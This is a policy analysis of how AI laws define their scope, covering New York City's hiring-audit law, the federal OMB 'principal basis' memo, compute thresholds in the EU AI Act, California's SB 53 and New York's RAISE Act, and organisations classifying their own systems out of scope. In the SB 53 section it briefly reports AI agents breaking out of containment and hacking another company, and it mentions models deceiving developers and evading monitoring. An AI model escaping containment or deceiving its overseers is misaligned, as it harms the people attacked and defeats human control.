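For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Vendors and hiring platforms thought the law was too broad. Industry commenters wanted to keep the criterion, and the department kept it. The researchers conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also knew of no product that fully replaced human judgement in hiring, so in practice the "substantially assist" criterion determined which tools the law covered.

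Auditors have a commercial interest in a wider law, and some of the paper's authors had commented on the draft. Still, employers' statements about themselves suggest the same conclusion.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the sample came from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. When the team wrote to the employers to check for anything it had missed, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

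The students found no audit on the websites of about 95% of the employers, but an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, or may use one lightly enough to stay out of scope. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

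The compliance rate, like coverage, can't be calculated because nobody outside the firms knows how many of them have a tool in scope. The 18 audits among the 391 employers would mean 45% compliance if 40 employers had such a tool, but 6% if 300 did. The number of required audits is also uncertain, since some employers may have published one without having to. One employer argued in a long disclaimer above its audit that the tool was not covered.

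The students also found employers that cited human review as their explanation. Some had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. Such a statement doesn't exempt an employer, because the law also covers a score that is one of several factors but carries the most weight. Applicants have no formal way to challenge these statements, and an applicant could encounter the same vendor's software at two firms but be protected by the law at only one.

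A year later the numbers were still small. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, whereas an industry survey found that more than 98% used applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the comparison doesn't give a compliance rate either. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. The other employers may have missed the annual deadline, dropped the tool or decided that it was no longer covered.

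Employers that accept that the rules cover them don't necessarily tell applicants much. In Wright and colleagues' sample, all but nine of 386 impact ratios were above the regulators' warning line of 0.8. But auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio under 0.8. Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants all belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the known applicants.

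### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached it.

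Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits.) The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the results appeared. They show that the city missed faults among employers that had accepted the law, but not how many other employers had wrongly decided that it didn't apply to them.

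The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could help it determine whether the law covers a tool if the interviews include how recruiters use the scores. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Applicants are unlikely to complain about an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply to it, because they get no notice that it uses a tool.

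Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department had seldom used the city's technology office when judging whether a tool was covered. Writing in August 2026, they mention no fines since the audit and warn employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The city council has meanwhile ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026).

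### Would a broader test work better?

Wright and colleagues would apply the law according to a tool's purpose. It would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The law would then cover the résumé software at every firm that bought it, and an inspector could confirm this by examining the product itself.

The existing rule has some merit, however, because it gives employers a reason to rely less on software, arguably one of the law's aims. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same. Whether applicants gained depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the software, and the law requires no audit of that.

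Connecticut has chosen a middle course. From October 2027, its law will cover technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to Cunningham and Witt. A score could be a substantial factor without outweighing everything else, so the law would probably cover the résumé software at 30%. Its duties are lighter than New York's because it requires written notices but not an audit.

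### The federal change to "principal basis"

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo required federal agencies to apply safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to flag such uses in their inventories.

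The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health or access to public services. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight.

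In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) judge that the set of covered AI "remains largely consistent" with the old policy. They point out that neither memo excludes a model for being too simple, so both cover logistic regression, including the models the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. The 2025 memo does exclude software that follows only human-written rules, which would have exempted Robodebt's averaging.

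The memo also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an official's signature alone does not exempt a system. To exempt it, the agency must conclude that the official's decision rests mainly on something other than the system. The memo presumes that a use is high-impact if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. New York's employers leave no such record when they decide that a tool isn't covered.

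Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the inventories before and after the change. In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, 16.5% of the uses they reported. In 2025 they flagged 445 as high-impact, or 12.3%. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of these, 175 were flagged in both years, 32 lost the flag in 2025, and eight gained it. For more than half of the 32 that lost it, agencies said the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision.

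Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The downgraded uses include machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort incoming threats by urgency. An agent presumably still decides what to do about each threat, so the agency's classification is defensible. But if the software ranks a serious threat last, an agent may not review it in time to act.

These downgrades account for little of the fall from 16.5% to 12.3%. If the 32 uses had kept their flags and the eight had not gained theirs, the 2025 share would have been about 13%. A change in NASA's reporting mattered more. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes how the agency began to report research projects it had previously left out and listed 425 uses instead of 18. Only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

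Many agencies did not give their entries stable identifiers, and about 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 have no match in 2025. Agencies may have retired or renamed these uses, or merged them with others. A lost flag also does not prove that an agency avoided its duties, because the use itself may have changed.

The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, so the figures cannot show that fewer systems now get safeguards. They also cannot show how many of the newly reported uses would have been flagged under the old wording. To find that out, someone would have to apply both tests to the same uses in the same year.

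According to FedScoop, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out in written determinations, about one for every four that they flagged. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the "principal basis" wording as their reason. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Some of the 110 would probably not have been flagged under the old test either.

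The true number of exclusions could also be higher. The memo's presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official who thinks a tool doesn't meet that test could conclude that the presumption never applied and there was nothing to record. Several agencies also edited their inventories around April 2026, when high-impact uses had to meet the safeguards or stop, and some removed the high-impact label.

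### The argument over the federal wording

The administration defends its new policy mainly as a way to reduce delay. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The memo adds that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. A tool that supplies one of ten facts in a file seems to need less testing than one whose score decides the case, and agencies have few people who can do the testing. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That could be a reason to concentrate on fewer systems, or a sign that agencies neglect the duty however many systems it covers.

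Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, objects that the new phrase is hard to apply. High-impact AI usually informs a person within a larger process, and Friedler told FedScoop that whether it is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". Friedler thinks the phrase may confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier.

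That question is close to the "assist" wording at the top of the table. An inspector could often answer it from the software's records by checking whether the official received the output before deciding. But the question would also cover a search tool or document summary that the official barely used. The federal memo already limits that problem by applying its safeguards only to decisions with a significant effect on rights, safety or similar interests. A summary of parking invoices would not trigger them even if the test were only whether the AI had assisted.

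## Definitions based on size

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models cover models above a certain size, regardless of how far a person relied on the software. They usually measure size by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while building the model. The lowest threshold in these regimes is 10^23 operations. The welfare office's workbook needed no training computation, and a bank could fit its loan regression with perhaps a few million operations.

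Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas its developer has to plan the computation in advance. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

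Training computation is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. Decent evidence supports the first link. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of training computation. On the paper's average figures, each tenfold increase in computation added about 0.39 points, around two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The link between capability and danger is looser, since a small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

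### The figures in the laws

| Regime | Training computation | Condition on the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, as a guide | None |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |

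The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, not from the Act. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model should also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Providers of such models mainly have to supply documentation. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

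The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a "frontier model" however capable it is.

SB 53 places some duties on every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. Each must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Only "large" developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill's supporters responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

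New York's legislature first passed a version of its act that measured size partly by cost, with a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs. Later amendments brought the act close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered computing providers and auditors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too.

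### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. To estimate how fast, Ho and colleagues first measured how much extra computation raises scores when the training recipe stays the same. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, scores rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. They then found that, with computation held constant, the scores of leading models rose by 0.297 points a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

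If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months.

The estimate of six is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama families were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues put the rate at about nine when they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods at each date.

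| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The calculation assumes that one score can describe capability and that all developers have access to the better methods, though companies keep many of them secret. It also assumes that the saving is the same at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, the requirement might fall quickly from 10^26 at first and more slowly afterwards.

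A fixed threshold can become too high or too low over time, depending on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to catch models with a dangerous capability, the threshold becomes too high as more models below it reach that capability, and these models are false exclusions. If the law is meant to single out a few leading companies, the threshold could become too low as computing budgets grow and ordinary developers eventually cross it.

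*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition. Under the final act, a state department recommends changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

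### Frontier models below the line

By the end of 2026, leading models were already below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the count includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts.

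The disclosure gives only an upper limit for one company's models, so it doesn't confirm the sixfold rate. But it shows that a leading model can fall outside California's definition of a "frontier model".

Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later releases a better one trained with 5 × 10^25. Both exceed the EU's threshold, and the duties apply to each model, so the company has to evaluate both.

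California's SB 53 places duties on the developer but defines most of them by reference to the developer's frontier models. The first model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only that model. The second model needs no report on release, and an incident involving it alone would not count as a critical safety incident. If the company had never trained the first model, it would have no duties under the law, despite its revenue and the second model's quality. New York's amended act should give much the same result, because it uses the same threshold.

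Anthropic presumably remains a large frontier developer, since "most" suggests that at least one model used more. Although the threshold is precise, usually only the developer knows whether a model exceeds it, so outsiders have to guess. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and some of its Opus models below it. According to Faisal, earlier outside estimates of these models' computation were far too high, so a regulator relying on them would have wrongly put models in scope.

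A model large enough to meet the definition can still escape particular duties. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the act, losing control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer can be reportable without either.

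### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a particular job. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, both the EU and California add the new computation to the old. If the first training run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later stages took 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and California's law covers the model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25, and a hospital that uses 10^21 operations to adapt the model to medical notes stays far below it. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. California counts a company as a frontier developer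 only if the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

These rules spare small companies that make small changes, and the original developer remains responsible for the original model. But a company could use very little computation to remove a model's safety training, and neither fine-tuning rule would make it responsible as a developer.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, so a student trained with 10^25 operations is outside the definition even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26. In the EU, the computation used to generate training examples with the teacher counts towards the student's total. The Act does not state that the much larger computation used to train the teacher also counts.

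The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. This keeps expensive distilled models from escaping the definition, but a regulator would have to know which model each one was distilled from.

Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of their data, because a student model's final training run doesn't include all the computation used to produce the model. The sixfold figure in the ageing calculation therefore omits one of the cheaper ways to put a capable model below a threshold.

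### Testing capability directly

If computation is a poor measure of capability, a law could base its threshold on test scores instead, but that threshold would also become outdated. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical maximum of about 93% due to errors in the questions. An 85% threshold set in 2020 would have covered no models at first, and would soon have been useless for telling the leading models apart.

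Harder tests postpone the problem, but people have to keep writing them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policy had given them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer that wants a low score can also test its model carelessly, which is harder to detect than a false count of operations.

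OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a measure that falls between computation and a test. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects better algorithms, at least in that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

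Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the later stages of training, when a model practises tasks and learns from the results. By Faisal's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss of 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. It could also push developers to shift effort from the first stage of training to the later ones.

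Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. This seems better suited to the risk than any single number, but developers couldn't know before training whether the law would apply. A regulator could keep using computation to decide which models must be tested, and use the test results to decide which are subject to the heavier duties, if the computation threshold is low enough to include efficient models.

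### Rules that attach to the company

The company in the earlier example could not exclude its better model if the duties covered everything it developed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and use. Such a rule would not need to change each time an algorithm improved.

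A rule based on company size would still need a test for which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of test as open in carrying out SB 53. In a proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, AI research spending above $500 million a year and more than 500 AI staff. Company size is a familiar criterion elsewhere. For example, US bank guidance on models uses a threshold of $30 billion in assets.

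The weakness of these definitions is that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of any particular model. A start-up with 40 staff could distil a dangerous model, while a large retailer's AI division might build nothing riskier than a product search. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advised against relying on general thresholds for developers and favoured using computation in combination with other measures. Under the initiative, a company would have to meet the scale tests and also control a system above a capability threshold that a new commission would set (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This would exclude the retailer but still not cover the start-up.

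Other proposals regulate how a company uses its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and making models more capable, with an independent auditor checking the figures. It would then limit the share that goes to capability research. A company could no longer escape regulation by keeping each model small, because the rules would count its total computing power.

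A company could describe capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still apply if companies reframed their work to avoid it. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to allow safety research and outside access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

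## How organisations classify their own systems out of scope

Most rules now in force would no longer apply if a company redescribed its work. The owner of a hiring tool or a fraud score can sometimes take it out of scope by changing a line on a form. But a system can be missing from a register for several other reasons, some of them good, and readers can't tell from the register which reason applies.

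### Five reasons for a missing system

Suppose a regulator expects to find an employer's résumé software on a register, but it isn't there. The employer may have relabelled it, changing "ranks candidates" to "organises applications" in its records while recruiters went on interviewing the top twenty names. It may have redesigned the tool to show recruiters only whether an applicant holds the required licence, or withdrawn the tool and cancelled the contract. The employer may also have applied the test for inclusion carefully and correctly concluded that the software never met it, or it may not have applied the test at all.

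| Explanation | What changed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Only the description | New wording in the records, but the same software and the same use by staff |
| Redesign | The software, or how staff use it | A dated change in code or procedure, and different results on the same cases |
| Withdrawal | The tool is gone | A cancelled licence and usage logs that stop |
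| Correct exclusion | Nothing | A written assessment that a second assessor can repeat with the same result |
| Failure to look | Nothing | No assessment on file, and nobody who can say who made the decision |

Almost all of this evidence is inside the organisation, out of reach of the students who searched New York employers' websites for bias audits.

Redesign is probably the hardest to judge. In the earlier example, an employer swapped the weights it gave to its software and its interview. This really changed the procedure, but the applicant failed under both versions. A reviewer could run 200 old applications through both procedures. If all 200 results are the same, the redesign has done little more than relabelling would. If 40 differ, the software has lost some of its influence, which may be what the legislature wanted.

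An owner may change a system's classification to evade oversight or to correct a mistaken entry. Only the description changes in both cases, so to tell which happened, a reviewer has to check whether the old classification was right.

An organisation can classify a system correctly by luck, without assessing it. If nobody assessed an employer's résumé software and it happens to be out of scope, the register is accurate, but the employer has no better idea how to classify its next tool.

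### Employers that gave up their tools

Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that people had described responding to New York City's hiring law by giving up AI processes they previously used. Some of his clients worried that they would now reach fewer diverse candidates, particularly in private equity and investment banking, where firms had often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. Paradox.ai, a recruitment software company, said many clients had contacted it with concerns.

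These accounts are second-hand and include no employer names or numbers. "We stopped using AI" could mean that an employer cancelled its software, switched off the ranking feature, or kept the ranking but told recruiters not to rely on it. In the last case, very little may have changed if recruiters still start at the top of the list.

Columbia News Service also reported that two of the roughly 25 companies that had posted audits later took them down. A company could have done this because it had stopped using its tool, or because it still used the tool but had decided that the law didn't cover it.

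### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a formal exemption from its high-risk class. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding on public benefits. The Commission's 2021 proposal classed any AI system with a listed use as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts such a system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

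The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A welfare office might use AI tools that fit each of them:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying income figures from scanned payslips into a form.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. It might make a clerk's finished letter easier to read.
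- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A monthly check for unusual refusals could qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

"Preparatory" is the loosest of these. A fraud score always comes before the investigator's decision, so an owner could describe it as preparation. The Act largely prevents this by always treating a system that profiles people as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "profiling" has the same meaning as in EU data protection law, which defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, reliability or behaviour.

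If the welfare office replaced its workbook with a machine-learning model that scored applicants for fraud, the model would be profiling them, and the office couldn't use the exemption however little its clerks relied on the score. The same goes for software that ranks job applicants. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for tools that handle documents. Even the pattern detector's eligibility is doubtful, because a tool that picks out a clerk whose refusals are unusual is arguably evaluating that clerk's work.

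Human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight exempted them. Under New York's rule, by contrast, an owner might be able to keep a system out of scope by relying on a human reviewer.

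Splitting a system into smaller tools also has limits. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the guidelines exempt a component only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The payslip reader might qualify when it fills in a form, but the case for exempting it would be weaker if its figures also fed the fraud model.

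### Who decides, and who checks

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A welfare office that builds its own tool is a provider, while an office that buys one relies at first on the vendor's classification.

A system's risk class depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Read literally, this would let a provider choose the risk class by how it describes the system. In draft guidelines meant to prevent this, the European Commission says that a clause in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses is not enough if the product's examples or marketing promote such uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not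 consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

A buyer can also become a provider by changing the purpose, like the bank that asked a general chatbot whether to lend.

The guidelines are not binding. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for them, but the European Commission did not publish the draft for consultation until 19 May.

The European Parliament's 2023 position would have required providers to notify an authority of their reasons and given the authority three months to object. The final Act requires no such notice. A provider must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must enter the system in the EU database. It has to hand over the assessment only if a national authority asks for it.

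The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out how an authority can later dispute a provider's claim that its system is exempt. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the claim evaluates the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

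Under this procedure, a provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine. To fine a provider for the classification itself, the authority has to show why the provider chose it, and the best evidence of that will often be the provider's own written assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the four conditions and the profiling exception unchanged. According to the complete text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 6 gained only three paragraphs, all about AI in regulated products, and Article 49, which contains the registration duty, did not change.

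The lawmakers kept registration for exempt systems, against the Commission's wishes, but they no longer require the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider still has to identify itself and the system, describe the system's purpose and state which of the four conditions it relies on.

Someone who looks up a hiring tool in the database will see that its vendor calls the work preparatory, but not why. (Systems for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see.) Lawmakers wanted to make registration cheaper and more proportionate, and they noted that authorities can still ask for the full assessment. But the provider has to write that assessment anyway, so a short summary would have added little work. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants have no right to ask for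 the full assessment.

The Commission must remove one of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. The summaries might also have made such evidence easier to find, because one database would have held several hundred short explanations. The Commission will now have to get the evidence from national authorities or from complaints.

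The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and for AI in regulated products they start on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Article 6, on which the duty to register exempt systems depends, but not the registration article. Providers have presumably had little reason to register exempt systems so far, and nobody can yet count how many will claim the exemption.

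Some systems will avoid the high-risk duties without being classified out of scope, because private firms can keep using older systems without those duties until the design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, this grace period applies to a type of system as well as to individual copies. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy of a résumé ranker to a private employer in November 2027, it could sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without the high-risk duties. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

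### Self-classification in the Dutch government

In a 2024 audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit, 70 government organisations classed most of their 433 AI systems as minimal risk, and nobody checked these classifications. The organisations also said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Since both groups are majorities of the same 433 systems, they must overlap, so at least some systems were classed as minimal risk without anyone having weighed their risks against their opportunities.

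That points more to organisations failing to check their systems than to deliberately relabelling them. Workload is a weak explanation, since 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed to the incentive to choose the lowest class and called for some form of oversight and control.

The audit doesn't show how many of the labels were wrong. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct impact on citizens or businesses. Many of those are probably minimal risk. To measure the effect of the incentive, an auditor would have to independently classify a sample of the systems and check whether the organisations' errors were mostly in one direction.

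Only 5% of the 433 systems were in the national register, but the 433 included many that were not in regular use. Of the total, 167 were experiments and the organisations had already ended 141. If those groups don't overlap, about 125 systems were in regular use. Even if all of the roughly 22 registered systems were among them, the register would have covered less than 18% of the systems in regular use.

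The organisations judged that 82 of the 141 systems they ended had performed as expected or better, and one reason they gave for ending systems was a lack of capacity to develop them further. A tool that disappears from an inventory may therefore have been useful and lawful, and withdrawn only because the organisation was short of staff.

The Court expected the AI Act to reduce the risks, but since the audit the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties that would require better answers. Public bodies have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use. The Court's percentages describe the position in 2024, and the number of systems has very likely grown since then.

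### When staying silent is cheaper

A simple inequality describes the incentive that Irrgang had in mind. If an owner considers only money, declaring a system costs more than staying silent when:

C > p × F

C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authority finds the undeclared system, and F is the penalty if it does.

Under New York's hiring law, an employer's incentive to comply depends heavily on how penalties accumulate. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500. If that were the only penalty, and the annual audit and notices cost $20,000 (an invented figure), skipping them would be cheaper even for an employer that was certain to be caught.

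Under the law, each day an employer uses a tool without the required audit is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation on the first day and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Over 250 working days, the maximum penalty for using an unaudited tool is $500 + (249 × $1,500) = $374,000. If the employer also failed to notify four applicants a day, there would be five violations daily, for a maximum of $1.87 million.

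| Violations the city proves | Maximum penalty | Silence is cheaper if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| One | $500 | 100%, and even at 100% |
| 250 days of use | $374,000 | 5.3% |
| 250 days of use and 1,000 missing notices | $1,870,000 | 1.1% |

If the city charged only about $500 per day of use, the total would be about $125,000 and the figure in the last column would be 16%.

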